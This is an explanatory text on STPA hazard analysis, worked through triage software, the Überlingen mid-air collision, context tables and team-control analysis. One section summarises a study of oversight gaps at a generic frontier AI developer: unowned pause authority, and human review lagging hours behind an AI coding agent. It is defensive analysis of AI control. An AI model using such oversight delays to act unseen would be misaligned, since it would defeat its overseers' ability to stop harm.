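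A control action serves a goal that the controller is responsible for, and the controller normally monitors the result. Influencing what someone does is not enough to count as control. When a pilot declares an emergency, air traffic controllers have to respond, but Leveson and Thomas still treat the declaration as feedback. The pilot has final authority over one aircraft, and the air traffic controllers remain responsible for all the traffic around it. By the same test, a patient who tells the nurse that his pain is getting worse is supplying feedback, even if she must act on it. The drawing needs an arrow for him, which an analyst who thinks only about databases will probably forget.

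Confusing the two kinds of arrow usually matters little. If the analyst labels a control action as feedback, the fourth step should still show what happens when it is late or missing. Leaving out a controller is more serious, because nobody will then examine its decisions.

An arrow means only that the design provides a way to send a command or information. The command may never arrive, or the person receiving it may have a good reason to ignore it.

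### People who are in the loop only on paper

Organisations often answer worries about automated decisions by saying that there is a "human in the loop." A box labelled "human review" is easy to add to a drawing, and it may stand for someone who can do very little. Dobbe sets out four conditions for control that work well as a test:

- **Goal:** the controller has objectives and safety constraints to enforce.
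- **Action:** the controller can affect the state of the system.
- **Observability:** the controller can find out what state the system is in.
- **Model:** the controller has a model of the process, and a person who supervises AI also has a model of how the AI behaves.

The Warsaw pilots failed the action condition for the spoilers and reversers. The triage nurse meets it, but she fails the observability condition when she works only from the screen. She may also fail the model condition if nobody has told her how little information the software has about each patient. A bigger override button would not help with either problem.

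Dobbe also uses the conditions to explain the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which more than 26,000 families were wrongly accused of fraud and a risk classification system played a part. The system had plenty of power to act, since it affected decisions about families, but Dobbe says it relied on illegitimate inputs, did not account for what a false accusation would do to a family, and had no safeguards. He argues that a proper model of the process would have led its designers to include legal protection for people who disputed a decision. Investigations were still under way when he wrote, and it is easier to sort a scandal into four conditions after it has happened. Still, the control diagram clearly lacks an arrow from families back to someone who could reverse the decision.

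For the same reason, he is wary of legal requirements for human oversight as a remedy. He cites earlier critics who found that such requirements had given shallow protection and could become a rubber stamp. Front-line staff then take the blame for failures they had little power to prevent.

### Putting time on the drawing

A controller can meet all four conditions and still be too slow. For each loop, the analyst should compare two times:

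time to notice + time to decide + time to act + time for the action to work < time until harm

Suppose, with invented figures again, that the software ranks an urgent patient low, and he will come to serious harm unless he is treated within 40 minutes of arriving. The nurse looks over the waiting room every 20 minutes, so in the worst case she notices him after 20. She takes six minutes to assess him and one to change his rank, and a treatment bay becomes free ten minutes later. The total is 37 minutes, so he is treated in time. Suppose the hospital then requires a senior clinician to approve each override, which might look like a safety improvement in a policy document. If approval takes ten minutes, the total becomes 47 and the patient comes to harm.

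Leveson and Thomas describe a trade-off between different control structures. A clear chain of command makes responsibilities easier to follow but slows reactions. Several controllers who can each stop the process will react faster, but each may assume that another will stop it. A designer can also let a senior controller bypass the one below in an emergency, as when pilots brake by hand.

The higher levels of the drawing respond even more slowly. At the invented miss rate used earlier, one urgent patient in 20, the software ranks about 0.6 urgent patients a day too low. If management reviews the overrides once a month, about 18 patients will have been ranked too low before the first review. If the vendor then takes 60 days to release a correction, the total reaches 54. The nurse may catch most of these errors, but the correction comes too late to help any of those patients. This is why the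 senior clinician, who is there every day, has the authority to suspend the ranking. The department therefore needs another way to rank ten arrivals an hour during a suspension.

Barrett and colleagues expect that where people supervise AI, control actions that come at the wrong time or last too long will be especially hard to prevent, because people and AI can work at such different speeds.

### Why include organisations at all

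Dobbe argues that improving a model can't be enough to make its use safe, which would mean that better rankings alone can't make the triage software safe. His best example is predictive policing. Developers can test a model that predicts crime and adjust it until its outputs look fair, but the police decide how to use it. If they already patrol some neighbourhoods too heavily, they will make more arrests there, and those arrests can become the data for retraining the model. The bias returns through a loop outside the software, so adjusting the model alone can't remove it. Because designers do not control everything that leads to harm, he concludes that institutions have to take responsibility for the rest, and that the control structure should include them. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025) responds from the same system-safety viewpoint to the International AI Safety Report,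 a survey of the risks of general-purpose AI.

In *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon make a related argument about how companies build AI. Existing methods tend to examine a dataset, a model or one kind of user interaction separately. When the researchers drew the connections between them, they found that missing feedback between teams was a common problem. For example, developers often train a model on a dataset that another group collected earlier and have no way to tell that group what is wrong with it, even though each team might do its own job well.

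Neither argument makes testing the model unnecessary. There is also little evidence on whether drawing all this leads to safer systems. The three case studies show that the analysis is possible, but the one on the sepsis tool rested mainly on a published paper and a preliminary meeting with the developers. *Beyond the ML Model* (2023), which applied STPA and FMEA to the development of image-generating software, was not a full analysis either. Interviews with 30 practitioners for *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* suggested that these methods could bring useful structure to their work but would be hard to fit into the fast pace of machine-learning development.

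Dobbe also warns that a control structure formalises who has power over whom, so drawing it can make an unfair arrangement look like a technical fact. In the triage drawing, patients appear only at the bottom, controlled by everyone else. He wants vulnerable people to have a say in the design, which here might mean giving patients a way to demand a second look.

### A control structure for an AI developer

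Carlucci and colleagues applied the approach to a much larger organisation. Their study of an AI coding agent examined a frontier AI developer, a company that builds the most capable general-purpose models. Such companies do not publish their control structures, so the researchers described a generic developer, using safety frameworks and other documents from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, along with laws from California and the European Union.

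The researchers analysed this description with STECA, which Fleming introduced in a 2015 thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In STECA, the analyst checks whether each control loop is complete, whether the safety responsibilities are adequate, and whether the controllers coordinate with one another. If the documents do not name a controller or any feedback, the analyst records the gap as a finding instead of guessing. The researchers made an exception for practices so common in the industry that a document might not mention them even if they were in place.

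They first used only the companies' own publications and enacted law, and marked each part of the structure as stated, implied or absent. They then compared the resulting requirements with outside evidence, including operational research, investigative reporting and whistleblower accounts, and classified each requirement as supported, violated or unknown.

The finished structure has 15 controllers: five AI systems, four pieces of security infrastructure and six human roles. A 21-row table shows who does what to which process, and with what feedback. The researchers used it to raise about 50 points on completeness or consistency. The documents were fairly detailed about day-to-day controls such as monitoring, access limits and code review, but much vaguer about who was in charge of them.

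Four control actions had no named person or team to carry them out:

- maintaining the policy on which sensitive internal resources the model may use
- assessing catastrophic risk from the company's internal use of its models, and writing the quarterly summaries that California requires
- pausing, restricting or rerouting the use of a model when confidence in it drops
- reporting safety incidents to the regulator, within 15 days or, for an imminent threat, within 24 hours

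The law can place a duty on a company, but someone in the company has to notice the incident and start the deadline running. The researchers found the same gap behind four of the technical controls. The documents describe the mechanisms that enforce rules on the agent, but not who writes those rules or keeps them up to date. A mechanism could therefore reliably enforce an outdated rule.

They also found that the documents name a senior safety executive who may temporarily allow the internal use of a model before a full audit is complete, but nobody with the matching authority to narrow its use. This imbalance is a little weaker than it sounds, because in their own table the same executive can "authorise or restrict" the scope of deployment as part of larger decisions about scaling. The third item in the list above is a clearer gap. A company may well be able to pull back a model that is already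 in use, but an outsider cannot tell who would give the order or what information would prompt it.

For their STPA, Carlucci and colleagues reduced the structure to three controllers, a safety and security team, a software engineer, and the AI agent, with the company's code at the bottom. Even this simple structure revealed a serious timing problem. The safety team can stop the agent, but its command may come after the agent has produced harmful output. The team may recognise the danger but be held up by the company's approval process, or the warning may sit in a queue. By the time the agent stops, other automated systems may already have used its output, so the company also needs a way to reverse the effects.

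Where the public documents specify a delay for human review, it is about 30 minutes after an interaction ends, and the agent's tasks can last for hours or a whole day. If the agent did something harmful one hour into an eight-hour task, a reviewer who relied on that channel alone would see it about seven and a half hours later. This delay applies to only one loop in the company's response, since the structure also includes controls that can block an action immediately.

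The researchers require oversight to have a delay shorter than the agent's "operational velocity." This compares a time with a speed, so it can't be tested as written. A usable version would compare the time needed to detect and stop a harmful action with the time before its damage becomes irreversible. They also propose a more practical fallback, which is to slow the agent down or hold its output until oversight can keep up. The emergency department doesn't have this option because it can't safely delay treating a heart attack.

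### Intended control and actual control

The study relies on public documents, which describe how a company intends to control its systems. What its staff actually do may be better or worse. Carlucci and colleagues accept this, noting that a control with no publicly named owner may have one in private, and they make no claim about any particular company. They kept the models deliberately simple and did not confirm that any of the hazards occur in practice. They also did not rank the hazards by likelihood or severity, because the data for that is not public. Their use of a language model may also have skewed what they considered, although they reviewed its output.

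Because the structure is a composite, it may include controls that only one company described, so the generic developer probably looks more complete than any real one.

So the study is weak evidence about how safe these companies are, but better evidence about what outsiders can check. Those checks matter most where the law already imposes requirements. If California obliges a developer to assess catastrophic risk, the public can reasonably ask who does the assessment and what information they get. The researchers turn each unknown into a specific request for such disclosure, and a company could answer many of these requests by describing its controls in more detail. The researchers separately used FRAM to explore whether those controls keep working under daily pressure.

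An analyst at a hospital has less excuse for relying on documents, because they can go and watch the work. The written policy may require the nurse to check the waiting room every 20 minutes. On a busy night she may check it only once an hour, while the receptionist, who has no authority over the ranking, calls out to her whenever someone looks ill. These calls are feedback, possibly the fastest in the department, and belong on the drawing with a note that they depend on who is at the desk.

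## Finding the unsafe decisions of a single controller

Once the control structure is drawn, the third step of STPA is to work out when each controller's control actions could lead to a hazard. Hardly any action is dangerous in itself. Moving a patient to the front of the queue could save a grey, sweating man, but doing the same for someone with a sprained ankle could delay treatment for a heart attack. As Carlucci and colleagues point out, a control action becomes unsafe in a particular context, so most of the work in this step is finding those contexts.

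### The four types

A control action can be unsafe in four ways. The train examples below are adapted from Thomas.

| Type | Train doors | Emergency department |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | The doors stay shut when passengers need to evacuate a stopped train | The nurse leaves an urgent patient with a low rank |
| Given | The doors open while the train is moving | The nurse gives an urgent rank to a man with a sprained ankle |
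| Given too early, too late or out of order | The doors close before passengers have finished getting off | The nurse moves an urgent patient up after the time limit |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | The doors stop opening halfway during an evacuation | The senior clinician keeps the ranking suspended after the vendor has fixed it, and the nurse falls behind |

"Given" includes giving an action in the wrong amount, such as braking too gently. The fourth type applies only to actions that last for some time, such as a suspension, and not to a change of rank, which is complete as soon as the nurse makes it. Thomas reports that early uses of STPA did not include "applied too long". It was added in 2011, after his more systematic procedure found unsafe actions that earlier analyses had missed.

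The analyst should not assume that other safeguards will work. If the software ranks an urgent patient low, that counts as unsafe even though the nurse might catch the error. Safeguards can also cause harm. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* gives the example of a check on a machine-learning model's output that suppresses correct answers.

### Writing an unsafe action down

A complete statement of an unsafe decision has five parts: the controller, the type, the control action, the context and the hazard. *Developing STPA Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) gives the example of a car's computer that provides the shift-to-park command while the vehicle is moving [H-1]. The computer is the controller, "provides" is the type, shift-to-park is the control action, "while the vehicle is moving" is the context, and H-1 is the hazard.

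A first attempt for the triage nurse might read:

> The nurse misses a sick patient because she trusts the software.

This doesn't name the action she should have taken or the hazard. Like a badly written hazard, it also includes a cause, which belongs in the fourth step. A better version is:

> The nurse does not give an urgent rank when an urgent patient ranks below less urgent patients [H-1].

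The context has to be specific, and it has to be the patient's actual condition, whatever the nurse believes. Thomas gives the example of a space station's robotic arm that captures a vehicle "too early". An engineer can do little with that description, but can design against a capture "while the vehicle's thrusters are on".

Reversing the statement of an unsafe decision gives a constraint on the controller. Here, the nurse must give an urgent patient an urgent rank when that patient is ranked below less urgent patients.

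### A formal version

In his 2013 dissertation at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Thomas put these statements into mathematical form so that software could help to generate and check them. He writes an unsafe control action as (S, T, CA, C):

- **S** is the source controller, such as the nurse.
- **T** is the type, either "provided" or "not provided".
- **CA** is the control action, which must be one that S can give.
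- **C** is the context.

The combination counts as unsafe only if it can cause at least one hazard, **H**, on the system's list. (The dissertation writes SC and Co for the controller and the context. The shorter letters come from his 2012 report, and avoid confusion with safety constraints such as SC-1.)

The formal version needs only two types because it handles timing separately, either as part of the context or in extra columns for "too early" and "too late". It also treats a command to stop something as a separate control action, which covers problems of duration.

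A context is a combination of values, one for each variable taken from the controller's process model. The number of contexts is the product of the number of possible values for each variable. The analyst finds the variables by reading the hazards. H-1 is about urgent patients and their ranks, so the table must include the patient's condition and rank. The controller also needs the values of these variables to tell safe contexts from unsafe ones.

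### The triage nurse's table

Take the nurse's action "give the patient an urgent rank", which includes the six minutes she needs to assess the patient and the one minute to change the rank. The three variables, again invented, are:

- **Patient condition:** urgent, worsening but not yet urgent, or stable.
- **Software status:** ranks the patient correctly, ranks the patient wrongly, or is off. When it is off, patients wait in order of arrival.
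- **Nurse load:** keeping up, or behind, which means that she can't reach everyone who needs her within the time limit.

That makes 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 contexts, or 36 rows with separate rows for "given" and "not given". Putting the two side by side makes them easier to compare, as in these six contexts:

| | Patient | Software | Nurse | Hazard if given | Hazard if not given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
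| 1 | Urgent | Ranks him too low | Keeping up | None | H-1, H-2 |
| 2 | Urgent | Off | Keeping up | None | H-1, H-2 |
| 3 | Urgent | Ranks him correctly | Keeping up | None | None |
| 4 | Urgent | Ranks him correctly | Behind | H-2 | None |
| 5 | Worsening | Ranks him correctly | Keeping up | H-1, H-3 | None |
| 6 | Urgent | Ranks him too low | Behind | H-2 | H-1, H-2 |

Giving an urgent rank is safe in context 1 but unsafe in context 5, where the worsening patient could go ahead of someone who is already urgent. There may be no such person in the waiting room, but STPA assumes the worst case. In context 4, the nurse spends seven minutes confirming a rank that was already right, while another urgent patient goes past the time limit.

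"None" means that the nurse's choice does not cause a hazard, though the department may still have hazards from other causes. The table also needs the timing columns because giving the rank in context 1 is safe only before the time limit.

In context 6, both choices are unsafe. If the nurse deals with this patient, someone else may pass the time limit, which violates SC-2. If she doesn't, he stays below less urgent patients, which violates SC-1, and eventually he passes the time limit too.

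### Checking for conflicts and generating requirements

Thomas defines three functions that let a program find such conflicts and turn the rest of the table into requirements:

- **HP(H, S, CA, C)** is true if hazard H results from controller S providing action CA in context C.
- **HNP(H, S, CA, C)** is true if hazard H results from S not providing CA in C.
- **R(S, CA, C)** is true if the requirements oblige S to provide CA in C.

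Three rules connect them, where ⇒ means "implies" and ¬ means "not". They apply to every controller, action and context, and H₁ and H₂ can be any two hazards, or the same one twice:

1. HP(H, S, CA, C) ⇒ ¬R(S, CA, C)
2. HNP(H, S, CA, C) ⇒ R(S, CA, C)
3. HP(H₁, S, CA, C) ⇒ ¬HNP(H₂, S, CA, C)

The first rule is that the requirements can't include an action that causes a hazard. The second is that they must include any action whose absence causes one. The third rule checks for conflicts, where acting and not acting are both hazardous. If there is a conflict, no set of requirements R can satisfy the first two rules.

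These rules require an urgent rank in two of the triage nurse's 18 contexts and forbid it in 13. In context 3, either choice is acceptable. The other two contexts, context 6 and the same situation with the software off, are conflicts.

A program can find a conflict but usually can't resolve it. If the hospital had ordered its hazards by importance, software could choose the less important one, but Thomas objects that it is generally unacceptable to design a system that causes hazards on purpose, and he prefers to change the design. The hospital could let the nurse give a provisional urgent rank on sight, which takes one minute instead of seven, and assess the patient later. That would make context 6 rarer, but more patients would get an urgent rank they don't need. The senior clinician could also send help, although the analyst would then have to examine how two controllers' actions combine.

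Thomas also applied the conflict check to a valve in a nuclear power plant, on the pipe that carries steam away from the steam generator. Closing the valve contains the damage if a tube in the generator ruptures, or if the steam pipe or the water supply pipe leaks. But it also cuts off a normal route for cooling the reactor. These three faults and the adequacy of backup cooling are four variables with two values each, which gives 16 contexts. Closing the valve and leaving it open are both hazardous in the seven contexts that combine at least one rupture or leak with inadequate backup cooling.

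After consulting nuclear engineers and regulators, he found that earlier safety analyses may not have considered these seven contexts for this valve. He provisionally decided to leave the valve open if only the tube had ruptured, and to close it if either pipe was leaking. Existing controllers did not take backup cooling into account and might close the valve after any rupture. The case shows that analysts can use the table to find a question that specialists may have missed. It does not show that the existing controllers were wrong, because he stressed that experts should review his choices.

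With those choices made, the controller must close the valve in 13 of the 16 contexts. Those 13 contexts reduce to one sentence that an engineer can review: close the valve if either pipe leaks, or if the tube has ruptured and backup cooling is adequate.

#### Requirements for a useful system

Requirements based only on a table of hazards can produce a system that is safe but useless. In the train example, keeping the doors shut at a platform is not hazardous if there is no emergency and nobody is caught in them, so no safety requirement would make the doors open at an ordinary stop. Thomas therefore adds a function FP(F, S, CA, C), which is true if S must provide CA in C to achieve a purpose F, such as letting passengers on and off. If FP is true, R must also be true. If FP and HP are both true, the system's purpose conflicts with its safety.

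Petzold and von Hanxleden (2024), in *From STPA to Safe Behavior Models*, make a similar addition, which they call desired control actions. They translate context tables into temporal logic, a notation for how a system behaves over time, so that a program can check a controller's design or generate a first version of it. A "given" entry becomes G(c → ¬a), which means that at every moment, if the hazardous context c holds, the controller does not send the action a.

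"Not given" is harder to translate because it has two meanings: the controller could have to send the action at every moment while the context lasts, or at least once before it ends. Petzold and von Hanxleden choose the second meaning, which suits an urgent rank because the nurse only has to give it once, though brakes may need the first. Their rule for "too late" requires the action at the first moment of the context. Software can do this, but a nurse who needs six minutes to assess someone can't, so a rule for her would need an explicit deadline. The analyst must also resolve any conflicts before using their method to generate a design.

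### When the table grows too large

Adding one more variable with three values would take the nurse's table from 36 rows to 108. Analysts can keep a table manageable in several ways.

The analyst can keep the table of contexts short by using broader variables. Thomas has a single "emergency" variable for the train, defined as anything that requires evacuation, instead of separate ones for fire, smoke and toxic gas. At a more detailed level, the door controller has ten sensor readings, which would make 1,024 contexts even if each had only two values. Thomas keeps the short table and separately defines how the readings set each variable, and a program can then generate the detailed table. The definitions need checking too, because a controller that misreads its sensors can do the wrong thing even if every entry in the short table is right.

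The analyst can also merge rows that have the same answer. If the train is moving, not opening the doors is safe whatever the other three variables are, so one row replaces eight. The nurse's 18 contexts shrink to five if the analyst only asks whether each choice is hazardous. One row covers all patients who are not urgent, and the other four cover urgent patients with or without an urgent rank, when the nurse is either keeping up or behind. But the merged table no longer distinguishes worsening patients from stable ones. Before merging, the analyst should check whether another action, such as taking repeat measurements, depends on that difference.

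When a table has to stay large, Thomas suggests writing rules and letting a program fill in the entries. One rule, that closing the steam valve without adequate backup cooling risks overheating the reactor, covers eight of the 16 contexts. The program can then report rows where rules contradict each other or where no rule applies. He has used a few rules to fill in tables with hundreds of rows.

*XSTAMPP 2.0* describes an open-source tool that generates context tables with an algorithm from software testing. Such algorithms can save work by covering every pair of values instead of every full combination. For the triage nurse, nine contexts would cover every pair, but both of her conflicts depend on three values at once, so a set of nine could miss them.

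*FASR* presents a tool that identifies unsafe control actions from a model of the system, although it notes that analysts still do most of STPA by hand. No tool can make up for a missing variable. For example, the nurse's table omits the patient's language and hearing, so she could fill in all 36 rows correctly and still miss the patient who waits longer because he speaks little of the local language.

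### Learned models and continuous outputs

The tables need discrete values, but speed, temperature and risk are continuous. Thomas recommends using the hazards to decide where to divide them. For the train doors, "stopped" and "moving" are enough, because opening them is dangerous whenever the train is moving. The values must also cover every possibility. For a door, "open" and "closed" leave out half-open. At Warsaw, "in the air" and "on the ground" would have left out the nine seconds when only one main gear was down.

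A machine-learning model often produces a continuous output too. Suppose the triage software estimates each patient's probability of being urgent and assigns an urgent rank to anyone at 10% or above. The threshold turns the probability into a discrete control action, "assign urgent rank", which the analyst can put in a table like the nurse's.

If a patient at 9% and a patient at 0.1% are both urgent, the table then puts both under "the software does not assign an urgent rank when the patient is urgent". But the software had some evidence that the first patient was ill, which the threshold discarded, and almost none that the second was. If its estimates are accurate, 9 of every 100 patients at 9% are urgent, and the threshold leaves all nine with a low rank. Lowering the threshold enough to include them would also move up the other 91, and at six minutes each, the nurse would need ten hours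 to assess all 100. Whoever sets the threshold is therefore deciding how many urgent patients the software will miss, and the table does not show that decision.

Some learned controllers don't have a threshold to examine. In *RL-STPA*, Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026) studied a simulated delivery drone that learned to fly through reinforcement learning, a method based on trial and error. The drone converts sensor readings directly into continuous flight commands, so listing every state and action is not feasible. They divided the flight into three phases (takeoff and navigation, obstacle avoidance, and landing) and looked in each for commands that were the wrong size, badly timed, missing, or right in kind but wrong for the context. This list mostly matches the four types, but it has no separate entry for a command that lasts too long.

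Senczyszyn and colleagues look for these actions by experiment, adding sensor noise, delays or wind and observing when the drone behaves dangerously. This can reveal unsafe behaviour that nobody would have thought to put in a table, but only under the conditions they test. They acknowledge that it can't guarantee safety.

The drone must stay at least 0.25 metres from obstacles and can fly at up to 15 metres per second. A table that lists distance only as "far enough" or "too close" would treat a drone hovering 0.3 metres from a tree the same as one flying at the tree from that distance at full speed. The second drone would break the limit in about three thousandths of a second. Time to collision would be a better variable than distance because it distinguishes these two cases.

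For the triage software, the analyst could divide the scores into three bands instead of two, with a middle band for patients just below the threshold. That would make the software's table longer, but it would identify a group of patients for the nurse to check first when she has time.

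## Finding unsafe combinations when authority is shared

The triage nurse's table shows when her own decisions are unsafe, but the software and the senior clinician can change the same queue. Two controllers can each act sensibly and still cause an accident together. This happened in 2002, when two aircraft collided near Überlingen, Germany.

### The Überlingen collision

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev TU154M was carrying 69 people from Moscow to Barcelona, and a Boeing 757 cargo plane with two pilots was flying from Bergamo to Brussels. Their paths crossed near Lake Constance at the same height, about 36,000 feet. According to BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), the official German account, both aircraft were under Zurich air traffic control.

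Both also had TCAS, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System, which works independently of ground equipment. If two aircraft come too close, their TCAS units coordinate so that one crew hears "climb" and the other hears "descend". Pilots call each instruction a resolution advisory.

Only one controller was on duty in the Zurich control room. His colleague had gone to rest at about 21:15, under an arrangement managers had tolerated for years. The remaining controller was working at two screens with separate radio frequencies, one of them for a delayed Airbus approaching Friedrichshafen. Technicians were changing the computer system that night, and their work had turned off the visual collision alert and the direct telephone lines to neighbouring control centres. An audible alert still worked, but nobody in the room heard it.

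Controllers at Karlsruhe got their own alert about two minutes before the collision and tried eleven times to call Zurich, but could not get through. The rules required them to coordinate with Zurich before contacting the aircraft.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | TCAS warns both crews of nearby traffic |
| 21:34:49 | The controller starts telling the Tupolev crew to descend quickly, in a message that takes nearly eight seconds |
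| 21:34:56 | The Tupolev pilot pushes the nose down. In the same second, TCAS issues "climb" in the Tupolev and "descend" in the Boeing |
| 21:34:59 | The Tupolev's copilot points out the advisory to climb. The instructor in command replies that the controller is guiding them down |
| 21:35:03 | The controller repeats his order, and the Tupolev crew acknowledge it |
| 21:35:10 | TCAS issues "increase descent" in the Boeing |
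| 21:35:19 | The Boeing crew report their TCAS descent to Zurich, but the controller does not hear them |
| 21:35:24 | TCAS issues "increase climb" in the Tupolev |
| 21:35:32 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet, and all 71 people die |

The controller knew that the aircraft were at the same height, and ordering one to descend 1,000 feet was a sensible way to separate them. He did not know what TCAS had advised, because the automatic link for sending advisories to the ground was not yet in use. TCAS had data on the heights and closing speed of the two aircraft, but not on his order.

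Either instruction would probably have prevented the collision if everyone had followed it alone. The Tupolev lost about 1,100 feet before impact, so if the Boeing had stayed level, it would have passed roughly that far above. If both crews had followed TCAS, the aircraft would have moved apart even faster. Instead, both descended at almost the same rate, and eight seconds before the collision they were less than 100 feet apart in height.

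#### Whose order came first

The rules did not make clear which instruction the Tupolev crew should obey. In one document, the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN agency for aviation standards, required pilots to avoid manoeuvring against an advisory. In another, it described TCAS as an aid and left the captain full authority to choose how to resolve a conflict. It also told controllers not to change an aircraft's path once the pilot had reported following an advisory. That rule could not help at Überlingen because the controller did not hear the report.

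The manufacturer described TCAS as a backup to air traffic control, but told crews to follow an advisory even when it conflicted with a controller's instruction, unless the captain invoked emergency authority. One section of the Tupolev's manual described looking outside and correctly carrying out controllers' instructions as the most important protection against collision, and TCAS as an additional tool. Another section prohibited manoeuvres contrary to an advisory. The Boeing's operator also prohibited them, and European guidance from 1998 gave the advisory priority in a conflict.

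Most of these texts favoured following the advisory, but the captain could have found support in his own manual for obeying the controller. The BFU named two immediate causes: air traffic control noticed the conflict too late, and the Tupolev crew descended against the advisory. It also named systemic causes, including the contradictory rules and the Zurich managers' tolerance of one-person night shifts.

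### Describing a team of controllers

Kopeikin's doctoral dissertation at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, *System-Theoretic Safety Analysis for Teams of Collaborative Controllers* (2024), extended STPA to systems in which several controllers work together. The extension, STPA-Teaming, starts with seven structural dimensions that Kopeikin, Leveson and Neogi set out in *Defining Collaborative Control Interactions Using Systems Theory* (2023). The right-hand column below applies them to Überlingen as an illustration.

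| Dimension | Possible values | Überlingen |
|---|---|---|
| Types of controllers | People, machines or both | Both |
| Hierarchy | Supervisor and subordinate, equals, or a mixture | Unclear, because the rules conflicted |
| Intent | Cooperative, adversarial or mixed | Cooperative |
| Connectivity | All connected, some connected, or none | Links between the TCAS units and from the controller to each crew, but none from TCAS to the controller |
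| Information exchange | Messages, observation, or prediction alone | Messages, one of which the controller did not hear |
| Roles | Set in advance, changing, or improvised | Set in advance, but inconsistently |
| Origins | Designed together, or first meeting in use | The TCAS units were designed together, but controllers had to plan traffic as if aircraft did not have them |

The framework also describes nine dynamics, which are ways controllers can interact as they work. Three concern what the controllers know and how they help each other. Controllers can keep their models of the situation consistent (cognitive alignment), coordinate directly with each other (lateral coordination), and supply parts of each other's control loops (mutually closing control loops). The receptionist does the last of these when she calls out to the nurse that someone looks ill.

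Another three concern authority. Several controllers may be able to give the same action (shared authority), one may hand control to another (transfer of authority), or the division of authority may change during the work (dynamic authority). The rest are changes in who is in charge (dynamic hierarchy), who belongs to the team (dynamic membership), and who can communicate with whom (dynamic connectivity). In Zurich, the team's membership changed when the second controller went to rest, and its connectivity changed when the telephone lines went off.

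Kopeikin and colleagues used the framework to classify 101 interactions described in the aerospace literature. In their sample, systems not yet in service had more complex interactions than systems already flying. They caution that the sample does not represent all systems, but the difference suggests designers are moving towards the kind of teamwork that is hardest to analyse.

Kopeikin's procedure looks for four problems with authority. A gap means no controller takes a necessary action, perhaps because none has the authority to. An overlap means several controllers can act on the same thing and may undo each other's work, as the controller and TCAS did with the Tupolev's height. A transfer can go wrong if one controller lets go before the next has taken over. A mismatch means the authority to act is separated from the responsibility or information needed to use it well. The controllers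 at Karlsruhe could see the danger but needed Zurich's agreement to intervene, and the Zurich controller, who could have intervened, had not noticed it.

### How STPA-Teaming works

The procedure keeps the four steps of STPA and leaves the first unchanged. In the second step, the analyst adds the nine dynamics to the control structure. Each controller's process model now covers the other controllers as well as the process. The triage nurse, for example, needs to know whether the software might change a rank she has just set.

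In the third step, which is the main addition, the analyst asks which combinations of actions are unsafe, rather than when one controller's action is unsafe. If two controllers can each give two actions, each of the four actions can be given or withheld, which makes 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 combinations. The analyst decides in which contexts each combination would lead to a hazard. A second table lists timing combinations, such as one controller starting an action before the other starts or finishes its own.

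At Überlingen, each crew could climb or descend, so the first table would have 16 rows. In one row, both crews descend, which is hazardous when the aircraft are at the same height on crossing paths. An analyst using a table for only one crew could easily miss this, because descending is safe if the other aircraft stays level or climbs.

In the fourth step, the analyst looks for causes of each unsafe combination. They first consider why each controller might act that way on its own, then use the nine dynamics to look for causes that arise between the controllers. Finally, they check the feedback, the paths that commands take and the process itself, much as in ordinary STPA.

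#### Keeping the number of combinations manageable

Three controllers with four actions each have 12 actions to give or withhold. An analyst who considers each action separately needs 24 rows, but covering every combination takes 2¹² = 4,096. With five actions each, there would be 2¹⁵ = 32,768 combinations. Context matters too, so checking the 4,096 combinations in each of the nurse's 18 contexts would take 73,728 rows.

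Kopeikin handles this through abstraction, leaving out details until they are needed, and uses an algorithm to automate part of the search. As a simplified example, suppose all three controllers can give the same four actions. If the analyst first asks only whether anyone gives each action, not who, that leaves 2⁴ = 16 rows.

There are seven ways for one or more of three controllers to give an action, so the row in which all four actions are given stands for 7⁴ = 2,401 of the original combinations. If those four actions can never occur together, the analyst can remove all 2,401 at once.

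This first table doesn't distinguish an action given by one controller from the same action given by several. The analyst can instead record whether none, one or several controllers give each of the four actions, which takes 3⁴ = 81 rows. They then need to name individual controllers only in the rows that might be hazardous.

#### How well it has worked

Kopeikin tested the procedure on a team of crewed and uncrewed aircraft and found causal factors that a previous hazard analysis of the same system had missed. This is encouraging, but a second analysis by any method might find something new, and a longer list of causes doesn't show that the resulting design would be safer.

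Ordinary STPA can also find some of these problems. Kopeikin and colleagues give an example from earlier work in which software proposes plans for a fleet of uncrewed aircraft and a human operator approves them. The software updates its plans so often that the operator never finishes reviewing one. An analyst using ordinary STPA could also have added "the other aircraft is descending" to a crew's table of contexts. STPA-Teaming makes the search more systematic, so finding these problems depends less on the analyst thinking of the right context.

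Bishop's *System-Theoretic Process Analysis of a Novel Airborne Laser Communication System* (2024) applies the method to an early design for laser links between aircraft. The losses it covers are failures of communication, and some of the scenarios come from poor coordination between controllers. Leveson supervised both theses, so the method still needs testing by people who had no part in developing it.

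### Four combinations in the emergency department

The triage example has at least one unsafe combination for each authority problem:

| Problem | What the controllers do | Context | Hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap | The receptionist does not enter the patient early, the software does not rank him, and the nurse does not override | An urgent patient is in line at the desk when the time limit passes | H-2 |
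| Overlap | The nurse gives an urgent rank, then the software lowers it | The patient is still urgent | H-1 |
| Transfer | The senior clinician suspends the ranking before sending the nurse help | Urgent patients are waiting and the nurse is behind | H-1, H-2 |
| Mismatch | The nurse asks for an urgent rank and the senior clinician does not approve it | The patient is urgent and overrides need approval | H-1, H-2 |

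The gap affects the man with chest pain who is ninth in line. Until someone enters him, he has no rank for the nurse to override. The receptionist could enter him first, but nobody has given her the authority to take people out of order. All three could follow their instructions while he waited past the time limit.

In the overlap, the nurse moves the grey, sweating man to the front. Ten minutes later someone records a normal pulse, and the software moves him back down, as its designers intended. Her table in the previous section listed the urgent rank as safe, which it was until the software changed it. The hospital could stop the software from changing ranks the nurse has set, but then the software couldn't move up a patient she had ranked low who later got worse.

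The safety of the transfer depends on whether the senior clinician sends help before or after suspending the ranking. Suppose 12 people are waiting and the clinician suspends the ranking first. At six minutes each, the nurse needs 72 minutes to assess them, and another 12 people will probably arrive in that time. Until she assesses them, patients wait in order of arrival, however ill they are. The same two actions would be much safer if the clinician sent help first.

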